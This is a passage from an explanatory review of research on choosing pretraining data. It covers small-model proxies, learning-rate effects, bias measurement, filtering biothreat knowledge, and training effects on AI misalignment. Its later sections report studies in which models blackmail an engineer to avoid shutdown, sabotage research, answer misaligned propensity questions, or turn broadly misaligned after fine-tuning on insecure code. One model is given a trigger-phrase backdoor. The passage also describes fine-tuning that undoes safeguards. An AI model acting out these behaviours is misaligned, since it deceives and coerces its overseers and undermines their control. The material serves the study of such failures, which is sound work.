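Their definition of decision accuracy uses the same measure for the small and the large models. The 90% for Minerva MATH therefore means that small models predicted which large models would give correct solutions more probability, not which would solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues found that, on two mathematics benchmarks, small models' probabilities predicted the large models' probabilities in more than 80% of pairs, but predicted their accuracy little better than guessing.

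*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) gets more information from each question by using a full written solution. For the DataDecide recipes, the researchers ran small models over step-by-step solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Their best measure was how often the solution's next token was among the small model's five most probable tokens, with more weight on common tokens. Decision accuracy was above 85% with models of 4 million parameters, which take about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's computation. Ordinary benchmark scores needed about 10,000 times as much computation to reach the same accuracy.

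This measure was chosen from 80 candidates after the results were known, and different measures worked best for the other prediction tasks, so it might do less well on new recipes.

### Extrapolating from several sizes

Ranking datasets at one small size assumes that the ranking doesn't change as models grow. Scaling laws avoid this assumption by fitting a curve to results at several sizes and extending it to the target. Magnusson and colleagues used a two-step method from earlier work. The first formula predicts a model's loss on a benchmark's correct answers from the computation used to train it:

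$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E$$

$C$ is the amount of computation. $E$ is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used, while $A$ and $\alpha$ determine how far the loss is above that level and how quickly it falls. The second formula converts the loss into accuracy:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

This is an S-shaped curve. With positive $a$ and negative $k$, accuracy starts near $b$ when the loss is high, rises fastest around $L_0$, and levels off near $a+b$. The researchers fit all seven constants to the small models' results, separately for each recipe.

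For example, suppose two recipes both have $\alpha = 0.2$, and we count computation in units of the smallest run. Recipe P has $A = 1.0$ and $E = 2.2$, and recipe Q has $A = 1.3$ and $E = 2.1$. On a test with four options per question, let $a = 0.75$, $b = 0.25$, $k = -4$ and $L_0 = 2.3$ for both.

| Recipe | Loss, smallest run | Accuracy, smallest run | Loss, 100,000 times the computation | Accuracy, 100,000 times the computation |
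|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.20 | 27.0% | 2.30 | 62.5% |
| Q | 3.40 | 25.9% | 2.23 | 67.7% |

Recipe P is better in small runs, but recipe Q overtakes it at 243 times the smallest run's computation. Ranking the recipes at the smallest size would lead to picking the wrong one for runs beyond that size, whereas an accurate scaling law would predict the reversal.

Magnusson and colleagues tested eight versions of the scaling laws, and at best they matched the decision accuracy of ranking at a single size with the same total computation. Every version needs models of at least three sizes, so with the same computation, even the largest has to be smaller than the models used for single-size ranking. The predictions also have to be very accurate, because the average benchmark accuracies of all 25 recipes lie within 7.6 points of each other. Using all the smaller sizes, five versions predicted the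 target models' accuracy to within about 3 points on average, which is still a large error compared with that range, and the other three missed by 17 to 65 points. However, an error that affects every recipe equally wouldn't change the ranking.

Ranking at a single size can work well only if reversals are fairly rare or small. The fitted trends often crossed, but the researchers couldn't easily tell real crossings from noise, so better scaling laws might still help. Patel and colleagues cite 2025 work by Lourie and colleagues, which found that only a minority of scaling laws for benchmark performance extrapolate reliably.

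Scaling laws can be accurate over larger gaps in model size for some measures. Heineman and colleagues used models of up to a billion parameters to predict the results of a 13-billion-parameter model. Their prediction for the average of 30 benchmarks was off by 2.3% with the usual scores and 0.4% with bits per byte. But they predicted only one model, so the result doesn't show whether the method could be used to choose between two datasets at that size.

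### Does each dataset need its own learning rate?

In DataDecide, every recipe had the same training settings at a given size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this apparently fair comparison can favour the wrong dataset. Developers normally tune the learning rate and other settings to the data they have chosen. The dataset they should look for is therefore the one that gives the lowest loss after its own tuning:

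$$D^* = \arg\min_{D}\,\min_{\lambda}\ \ell_{\text{val}}\big(\theta(D;\lambda)\big)$$

Here $\theta(D;\lambda)$ is the model trained on dataset $D$ with settings $\lambda$, and $\ell_{\text{val}}$ is its loss on validation text held out of training.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated this problem by training 125-million-parameter models on DCLM and on a version with a stricter filter against repetitive documents. They used two similar learning rates, both close to the best, and three seeds. At the lower rate, the original DCLM gave a lower loss and a higher average score on five benchmarks, but at the slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better. The researchers think that more repetitive text favours a lower learning rate.

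They saw the same problem when they trained billion-parameter models on six mixtures of web text that an automatic filter had rated better or worse. At a learning rate of 0.003, a mixture with 70% of the better text looked best. After tuning, its loss was more than 0.05 higher than the 50% mixture's. In this case, any learning rate below 0.001 would have given the right ranking.

A single training step shows how the learning rate can reverse a ranking. The usual update takes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla\ell(\theta)$, with learning rate $\eta$ and training-loss gradient $\nabla\ell$. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point, gives the resulting change in validation loss:

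$$\Delta\ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\,\underbrace{\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell}_{a} \;+\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\underbrace{\nabla\ell^{T} H\,\nabla\ell}_{b}$$

The alignment $a$ is large when training on the data would change the parameters in much the same way as training on the validation text. The matrix $H$ describes how the validation loss curves, and a large positive $b$ means a long step overshoots. Because the alignment term grows with $\eta$ and the curvature term with $\eta^2$, the ranking depends on alignment at low learning rates, and curvature matters more as the rate rises.

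Suppose dataset A has $a = 2$ and $b = 30$, and dataset B has $a = 1.5$ and $b = 10$:

| Learning rate | Change in loss with A | Change in loss with B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0185 | −0.0145 | A |
| 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.10 | B |

The ranking reverses at a learning rate of 0.05. Wang and colleagues therefore propose training the small models with a tiny learning rate, at which the curvature term is negligible.

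But this calculation doesn't explain why the dataset that wins at a tiny learning rate should also win after tuning. In the example, a tiny learning rate favours A, but B wins after tuning. The best single step on A uses a rate of 0.067 and lowers the loss by 0.067, while the best step on B uses a rate of 0.15 and lowers it by 0.113. The evidence for the method comes instead from Wang and colleagues, who prove that a low enough rate gives the right order for a much simpler type of model, if the model is wide enough, and who test the method on real language models.

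The researchers tested 23 data recipes, including the Pile with one source removed, established web corpora, and corpora with different filters. For each recipe, they separately tuned the learning rate, batch size and weight decay of target models with 774 million and 1 billion parameters. They compared the recipes' ranking on the target models with their rankings on three small models of 70 to 125 million parameters. The whole project took more than 20,000 training runs.

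With standard learning rates, the small models' rank correlation with the 774-million-parameter target was below 0.75. With rates under $10^{-4}$, it was above 0.92 for all three small models. A tiny rate also raised the correlation between a 125-million-parameter model and the 1-billion-parameter target to more than 0.95. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, correlations of 0.75 and 0.95 would correspond to decision accuracies of about 78% and 90%.

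The paper gives two values for the tiny rate in that last comparison, $10^{-5}$ in the introduction and $10^{-6}$ in the figure that shows the result. A separate test at $10^{-6}$ found that a small model's loss at that rate closely tracks the same model's loss after tuning. For practical use, the paper recommends a rate between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, or 10 to 100 times below the standard rate. The exact value probably matters little, since the rankings were good across this range.

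Tiny learning rates also made the rankings vary less between seeds and emerge early in training. A 70-million-parameter model reached a correlation above 0.95 after about 27% of its training steps. All the experiments used each text only once, and Wang and colleagues leave open how to design small runs for a target model that repeats its data.

### Choosing settings to fit the question

The DataDecide figure of 80% measures how well small models predict larger ones when neither has settings tuned to the data. A developer who intends to tune the final model needs to know how often the same small models would pick the better dataset after tuning, which the figure doesn't show. The developer can estimate this by using a tiny learning rate or by trying several rates for each dataset.

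When measuring Reddit's effect on bias, it is correct to train the models with and without Reddit using the same settings, because the definition of a dataset's effect holds the training procedure fixed. But the result applies only to those settings. If Reddit raises bias at one learning rate and lowers it at a slightly different one, a claim about Reddit's effect in general would be misleading. Running the comparison at two or three reasonable learning rates would reveal such a reversal.

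Separate tuning makes more sense for estimating how a company's model would have behaved if the company had left Reddit out. The company would probably have adjusted its settings to the remaining data, and that adjustment would be part of the effect of leaving Reddit out. But companies tune mainly for low loss or high benchmark scores, and the settings that achieve this may not minimise bias.

A tiny learning rate is a poor choice for studying behaviour directly, because models learn so slowly that they may not show the behaviour of interest. Wang and colleagues consider such rates impractical for full training for the same reason. Small models trained this way are useful for ranking datasets by loss, but the ranking depends on the validation text. The dataset that best prepares a model to predict the Pile may not be the one that makes an assistant fair or honest.

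### Beyond a billion parameters

The largest target models in DataDecide and the learning-rate experiments have about a billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Going from 150 million to a billion parameters in DataDecide multiplies the computation by about 50. A developer planning a model with hundreds of billions of parameters has to extrapolate much further, and the 80% figure may not hold across such a large difference in size.

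Reasoning is especially hard to study in small models because it often appears reliably only above 7 billion parameters, as Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) note in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*. Their method, rBridge, measures how well a small model predicts reasoning written by a leading model, giving more weight to the tokens that matter most for the task. They tested proxies of up to 1 billion parameters and targets of 1 to 32 billion. On six reasoning benchmarks, rBridge scores correlated more strongly with the target models' performance than scores from the other methods they tried. A relationship they fitted on one pretraining dataset also carried over to another, for models of 1 to 7 billion parameters.

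This is encouraging evidence at a larger scale, but it doesn't repeat DataDecide with larger targets. Patel and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they knew of no comparable set of models for testing dataset choices on reasoning benchmarks. Their own dataset rankings used DataDecide's 1-billion-parameter targets and multiple-choice tests.

All of these figures also describe accuracy or loss, so they don't show how well small models predict larger models' propensities, such as a tendency to insult or deceive users. For simple bias tests, researchers can check this with little compute by running new evaluations on the DataDecide models and calculating decision accuracy from the bias scores. For assistant behaviour, they would also have to post-train the models, and the smallest ones may never produce coherent replies.

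Measuring probabilities could help here too, because training on Reddit may raise the probability a small model gives a harmful reply long before the model would write one. The mathematics results are a reason for caution, so a researcher would have to check in larger models whether a higher probability of harmful text goes with more harmful behaviour.

Measuring the effect at several model sizes is better when the budget allows. If removing Reddit data lowers bias by a similar amount at 150 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, a reduction at 7 billion is a reasonable guess. If the effect shrinks or changes direction as models get larger, the small models are a poor basis for predicting the large one.

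## What dataset experiments have found about bias, misalignment and dangerous knowledge

### Removing Reddit and mixing corpora

In November 2026, Yahia and colleagues used two benchmarks of paired sentences, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, to measure social bias in 25 DataDecide models, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on a different recipe.

When Reddit was removed from Dolma, the trained model favoured racial stereotypes more often on one of the two benchmarks and less often on the other. Reddit might affect different racial stereotypes in different ways, but chance could also explain at least one of the changes.

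The other removals are just as hard to interpret. Removing any of the tested sources raised scores for stereotypes about physical appearance on CrowS-Pairs and about religion on StereoSet. Each source may counteract such stereotypes, but all the removals were compared with the same baseline model, which may have scored low by chance.

Mixing two corpora didn't produce a steady trend either. The StereoSet score was 61.0% with Dolma alone, 61.8% with 25% DCLM in the mixture, 61.4% with 50%, 63.5% with 75% and 61.9% with DCLM alone. The mixture with 75% DCLM scored higher than either corpus alone.

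We can estimate how much of this could be chance from another of the paper's experiments, which tested ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models that differed only in their seeds. Their overall scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on StereoSet and 1.2 on CrowS-Pairs. If the DataDecide models vary as much, the highest and lowest scores among five equally biased models would differ by about 2 points on average. The five mixtures differed by 2.5 points, so the odd pattern may be due to chance. Scores for narrower categories are even less reliable. For example, appearance scores on CrowS-Pairs differed by up to 19 points between seeds. Researchers could check these results by testing DataDecide's other two seeds for each recipe.

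Quality filtering had a larger effect on one corpus. Keeping only the documents a classifier rated in the top 10% raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for a collection of web text but lowered it by 1.9 points for DCLM. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, two single runs on the same data would differ by more than 3.4 points about one time in 20. The 3.7-point rise is slightly larger than that, but it is one of many comparisons, so it could still be due to chance.

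Yahia and colleagues also followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through every stage of training. The model acquired most of its bias in the first 7% of pretraining, and its overall bias scores changed little during midtraining and post-training. The researchers conclude that developers need to reduce bias during pretraining. This is plausible, but the result covers only the data that OLMo 2's developers used in the later stages. Data written specifically to counter stereotypes might reduce bias more.

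### Filtering out text about biological threats

Dataset experiments have produced clearer results on factual knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) tested whether filtering a model's training data can stop it from learning about biological threats. Such filtering would be most useful for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and train them further to undo a safeguard.

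The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM, then on 50 billion tokens of selected text in midtraining. To build a filter, they had a language model extract scientific terms from papers related to biological threats. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms, including 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A strong version removed every flagged document. A weak version did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so those trained on filtered data repeated some of the remaining text.

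To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored a separate selection of questions by answer text, without showing the options.

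| Filter | Threat questions, options shown | Threat questions, scored by text | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The filtered models did little or no better when scored by text, but they scored about 10 points above chance when they could see the options. They may have kept some of the knowledge or used clues in the options that the screening missed.

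The drop in threat knowledge is probably not the result of one unlucky training run. O'Brien and colleagues trained two more models with other combinations of the filters, and all four filtered models scored within 3 points of each other on both versions of the test. However, all four were compared with the same unfiltered model. Small differences in the table are harder to interpret. The weak filter seems to have raised the average general score by almost 2 points, but nearly all of this gain came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. It isn't obvious why removing biology would help with that. If such a change can arise by chance, a real loss of a point or two in general ability could go unnoticed.

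The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models, or training them further on a smaller dataset, in this case 305 million tokens of scientific papers on the filtered topics. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred steps or fewer are consistently enough to undo existing safeguards, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000. The filtered models also kept their low scores after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, which quickly disabled circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. This suggests that circuit breaking had only suppressed the knowledge, whereas the filtered models had never learned most of it.

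Filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. They answered well when the prompt included the abstract of a paper with the answer in it, so an assistant with a search tool could get around the filter. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using such passages, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

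O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the questions. If so, a higher score on this kind of test doesn't always mean more knowledge. WMDP-Bio measures only factual recall, so the results don't show how much a model could help somebody make a weapon.

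### Training on documents about AI

A model is misaligned if it acts against the intentions of its developers or users, for example by deceiving them to avoid being shut down. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that behave this way. A model trained on them might learn to expect such behaviour from an AI assistant, and behave that way itself when told that it is one. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment, in *Alignment Pretraining*.

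The experiment compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each with 500 billion tokens of pretraining on DCLM and 50 billion of midtraining. The baseline started from O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered pretraining checkpoint. A second model trained on filtered data. The filter removed most text about AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and repeats of other documents filled the gap. The other two models trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents written by language models. One model's documents described AI systems that misbehave in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AI systems that behave well. Each set added 5 billion tokens to pretraining and 500 million to midtraining, about 1% of the total.

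The test is a propensity evaluation with 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI system has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. Tice and colleagues based their synthetic documents on the article questions and kept the textbook questions as a held-out test. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training:

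| Model | Article questions | Held-out textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| AI text removed | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Misalignment documents added | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Alignment documents added | 9.2% | 5.9% |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison. Both models were trained on the same amount of synthetic text, about similar situations and in the same range of formats. The documents differed mainly in what the AI system in them chose to do. The models' scores differed by 42 points on the article questions and 34 points on the held-out ones.

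The 14-point fall after filtering is harder to interpret because the filter removed text about AI in general, not just stories about AI that turns against people. It removed any document that mentioned a company such as OpenAI or a technical term such as "large language models", and any document in which a word like "robot" appeared together with a word like "dangerous". It even removed a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on professional networking.

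The test format may also account for some of the fall. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to pick whichever option came first. Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders, so this tendency pulls a model's score towards 50%. On most of their prompts, the models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. At 60%, position would decide one answer in five, and a model that otherwise chose the misaligned action 31% of the time would score about 35%. This could explain a few points of the difference, but not all of it.

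On a separate personality test, the filtered model chose answers associated with manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy more often than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that its answers were closer to random because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

### How close the documents were to the test

For each article question, Tice and colleagues generated an average of about 2,800 alignment documents in which an AI system faces a similar situation and makes the right choice. Such a direct connection between training data and test questions is unusual, and in an ordinary test of knowledge it would count as a form of contamination. They did it deliberately to make any effect as large as possible, and results on the held-out questions show that the model hadn't just memorised particular answers.

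The held-out questions were similar to the others, though. The same model wrote both sets in the same two-option format, and they cover many of the same concerns, such as deception and the pursuit of power. The results show that the effect carries over to new questions of this type, but not that the model would behave better when writing freely or carrying out a task. A model can also do well on the test if it can identify the answer its developers would approve of. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when Tice and colleagues told it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when they told it to answer as a misaligned AI would.

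Two other sets of documents worked much less well when added in midtraining than the documents based on the questions. One contained public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion. The other contained stories about a virtuous character identified only by a special symbol. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the question-based documents' similarity to the test may be the main reason for the difference. They also point out that much of the text in the stories was plot and scenery, so the stories contained less information about how an AI system should act.

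### What remained after post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, with about 2 million example conversations followed by about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They then repeated the test, both without a system prompt (a general instruction placed before the conversation) and with one telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. These are the results on the article questions:

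| Model | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| AI text removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Misalignment documents added | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Alignment documents added | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |

The alignment documents still made a large difference, although the model trained on them became slightly worse without the system prompt. Tice and colleagues think this is because the safety examples in post-training dealt with users' harmful requests, not with AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Post-training that targeted those problems might have narrowed the gap between the models.

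The model trained on misalignment documents was the worst of the four before post-training, but afterwards it surprisingly chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered and filtered models. The same reversal occurred on the held-out questions. This may be because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has a clear internal representation of it, an explanation Tice and colleagues take from earlier work on toxic text.

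The timing of the documents complicates that explanation. Tice and colleagues trained more models that saw 500 million tokens of synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. The table gives the rates on the article questions, without a system prompt after post-training:

| When the model saw the documents | Misalignment documents, before and after post-training | Alignment documents, before and after post-training |
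|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 50.8%, 26.9% | 9.2%, 13.2% |
| Midtraining only | 67.2%, 44.6% | 6.0%, 24.2% |
| Extra final stage only | 73.5%, 45.7% | 0.9%, 15.2% |

Before post-training, late documents had larger effects on the models, even though there were only about a tenth as many of them. The two models that saw misalignment documents late also stayed worse than the unfiltered model after post-training. So early exposure may be what helped, or one training run may have been unusual. During the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, the model that saw misalignment documents throughout became much less misaligned while still training on them, which Tice and colleagues couldn't explain.

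Models trained on alignment documents scored somewhat lower on general ability. The average over seven benchmarks was 49% for the unfiltered model, 45% for the model that saw alignment documents throughout training, and 47% for both models that saw them late. Two tests showed larger drops, from 85% to 74% on the easier ARC questions and from 66% to 55% on PIQA. But when Tice and colleagues added the same documents to the filtered data, the model scored 84% and 66% on those tests, almost the same as the unfiltered model, so the documents alone are unlikely to explain the drops.

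### Error bars over prompts and missing seeds

Tice and colleagues report standard errors of about 1 or 2 points for most of these misalignment rates, calculated from eight versions of the prompt (four wordings, each with both orders of the options). These errors don't include variation between training runs. The researchers didn't repeat any condition with another seed, because each run took about 20,000 H100 hours and cost roughly $35,000.

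The lack of repeated runs matters less for some results than for others. Tice and colleagues trained six models on alignment documents, across two base corpora and three timings. Before post-training, all six chose the misaligned action less than 10% of the time on the article questions. Some of the models share a pretraining checkpoint, so they aren't fully independent, but chance is very unlikely to have produced a drop of about 35 percentage points in all six.

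The evidence for the 6-point rise from misalignment documents is weaker, because the rise comes from one pair of models and disappeared on the held-out questions. The much larger rises in models given the documents late in training are better evidence that such text can increase misaligned choices. The fall after post-training most needs another run, because it was unexpected and appeared in only one of three comparable models. The capability losses have the same weakness. Adding the documents also changed the order of the rest of the data, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this alone may have caused some fluctuation.

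### The same documents in a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of these documents on a model similar in size to the company's o4-mini. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model, one with 340 million tokens of alignment documents, one with the same amount of misalignment documents, and one with neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, but left out safety training because it might have hidden the documents' effect.

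On the original questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the first study. On most of the seven chat tests, the versions trained on alignment and misalignment documents scored about the same. The alignment documents led to better behaviour in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, while the misalignment documents did so on a test of concern for human well-being. In tests where the model had to carry out tasks, such as programming problems that it could pass only by cheating, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

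On the chat tests, models trained on either kind of document scored at least as well as the model trained without them. OpenAI suggests that any text about AI alignment may help by making the subject more prominent in the model. But the model trained without the documents didn't get 340 million tokens of other text in their place, so the improvement might come from extra training on synthetic text of any kind.

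These results are consistent with the original finding, because the effect appeared on the questions that most closely matched the documents. However, they make it risky to treat a score on those questions as a measure of general alignment. The effect might also have spread further if the model had been trained on more documents, or on the documents from the start of pretraining.

### Narrow fine-tuning, broad misalignment

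Small fine-tuning datasets can change a model's behaviour. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI, yet the resulting model's answers to open questions on unrelated subjects sometimes included dangerous advice or the claim that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of eight questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

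Betley and colleagues changed the dataset to test several possible causes of this result. To check whether any fine-tuning on code would have this effect, they trained a model on secure code, and it stayed aligned. They then kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a computer security class, and that model also stayed aligned. The assistant wrote the same kind of code as in the original dataset, so insecure code alone can't cause the misalignment. The effect seems to depend on the assistant harming a user who doesn't expect it.

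The insecure-code model also behaved differently from a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It was more likely to refuse a harmful request but gave more misaligned answers to ordinary questions, so the insecure-code training had done something other than remove the model's safeguards. Another model was trained to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. It gave misaligned answers mainly when the phrase was present, so a test without the phrase would have missed most of the effect.

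Alignment documents in pretraining don't seem to prevent narrow fine-tuning from making a model broadly misaligned. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. All four became broadly misaligned on each dataset, including the model that had chosen the misaligned action least often before this fine-tuning. No version of the pretraining data consistently led to less misalignment than the others.

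### Topics, tasks and an artificial language

Most studies of emergent misalignment changed the topic of the harmful examples but kept the same type of task, usually giving advice. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, May 2026) varied topic and task separately. The researchers combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) to make 12 datasets. Each had 4,100 training prompts, with a good and a harmful response to every prompt. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on the harmful responses from one dataset at a time and tested them on all 12.

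Misalignment spread more easily to new topics than to new tasks. For example, a model fine-tuned on harmful medical tutoring would tend to give harmful finance tutoring too, but its summaries of medical texts would be less affected. Advice and tutoring were an exception, as training on either strongly affected the other. This may be because both tasks let the model tell the user directly what to do.

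Some of the difference between tasks comes from the test prompts. A question about a risky investment leaves room for a fluent but harmful answer, whereas a request to summarise a passage about mathematics leaves very little. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room each prompt left, and prompts with higher ratings produced more misaligned answers. A low rate of misalignment on summaries therefore doesn't prove that the fine-tuning had less effect on the model. But differences in the prompts can't fully explain why models fine-tuned on tutoring gave more harmful answers to the same tutoring questions than models fine-tuned on critique did.

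The researchers also built an artificial language so that they could control exactly how similar topics and tasks were. Each prompt is a sequence of hidden "steps", which represent ideas, and each step can appear as several different strings of tokens. A topic determines which steps can occur and which steps can follow each one. A task determines which steps the model must reproduce in its answer. Every task has two valid answers, such as the last step in the sequence or the first, and the researchers labelled one aligned and the other misaligned.

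They pretrained a small model (the size of the smallest GPT-2) on this language and trained it to give the "aligned" answer everywhere. They then fine-tuned it to give the "misaligned" answer for one topic and task, and measured how much more often it gave that answer elsewhere. The misaligned answers again spread more between similar tasks than between similar topics. They also spread further from tasks the model had learned well, though this correlation is based on only six tasks.

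Nothing in the artificial language is harmful, since the two answers differ only by label. The pattern can therefore arise without any ideas about good and evil in the training data, and the experiment may be better evidence about how fine-tuning generalises than about misalignment itself. Work on real models has linked emergent misalignment to internal features that resemble a character or persona, but a model of this artificial language has no human characters to learn from. The same paper also examines subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from apparently unrelated text.

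Misalignment was easier to reverse than to induce in a particular area. Askin and colleagues reduced it nearly to zero by fine-tuning the misaligned models on good responses from almost any of the 12 datasets, even when the topic and task differed from those that had caused it.

### Training on cases like the test

Developers also have to choose data that will improve behaviour in situations they haven't thought of. Anthropic faced this problem when some of its Claude 4 models blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several datasets for fixing this, mainly by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

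Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI system resisting temptation in very similar scenarios. Although every example showed the right behaviour, the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses to the same kind of scenario, with the assistant also explaining its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. Because the situations and final decisions were alike in both datasets, this is fairly good evidence that the explanations made the difference. They got similar results when they repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 examples per dataset, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

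In the most efficient dataset, the user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so Claude has nothing to gain. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios that more closely resembled the test.

The bigger difference appeared in a separate automated audit for many kinds of bad behaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, even with the larger dataset, while the advice dataset gave the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases can therefore be harmful, because it removes a warning sign without removing much of the underlying problem. They saw something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had been trained on such scenarios. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often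 than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

Which property of the advice dataset made it work is less clear. In the last step of producing it, Claude rewrote each response to fit the company's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, only slightly below the original 22%. Kutasov and colleagues describe this rewriting only for the advice data, so the advice dataset differed from the test-like datasets in both its subject and the quality of its answers. To separate the effects of the two, they would need to rewrite the test-like responses in the same way and run the audit again.

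Anthropic also trained models on synthetic documents but, unlike Tice and colleagues, did not base them on the test. Documents about the constitution, combined with fictional stories about admirable AI systems, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted after reinforcement learning. The blackmail result is more encouraging for stories than the one in *Alignment Pretraining*. But Anthropic used larger models, different stories and its own post-training, so comparing the two studies can't show which of these explains the different results.

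### When later data conflicts with earlier data

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., September 2026) tested how well alignment midtraining holds up when the later training data is imperfect. In the paper's invented world, a model assigns ships to trade routes, either by following a charter of seven rules or by choosing the cheapest option. The researchers midtrained models on documents describing one of these policies, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 decisions in which both policies lead to the same choice. Since these decisions don't favour either policy, any preference the model shows afterwards should come from midtraining.

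After midtraining on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter in 90% of the cases where the two policies conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with decisions that favoured the cheapest option, the rate fell to 13%. In the reverse experiment, a model midtrained to seek profit made the profitable choice in 92% of cases, and this fell to 46% when 2% of the examples favoured the charter.

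The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted hundreds of millions of tokens of further training, while this preference reversed after 164 examples. The difference would make sense if the filtered models had to learn many missing facts, while reversing the preference only required choosing between two policies the models could already carry out. Tice and colleagues' models kept their low misalignment rates through 728 million tokens of extra training on code and multiple-choice questions, but that data had nothing to do with misalignment, so there was no reason to expect it to change those rates.

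Baines and colleagues also tested whether midtraining can teach rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrate. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air on documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on decisions that followed five of the charter's seven rules. Its decisions followed the other two rules in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for a model midtrained on an equal amount of unrelated text. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when the midtraining documents described those two rules without giving examples of anyone following them.

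The effect of the charter documents also depended on the fine-tuning method. In another Gemma model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points when the researchers fine-tuned it on example decisions, but by only 8 points when they used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. All of the experiments were set in a fictional world with a simple choice between rules and profit, and Baines and colleagues note that their training may not match what leading companies do.

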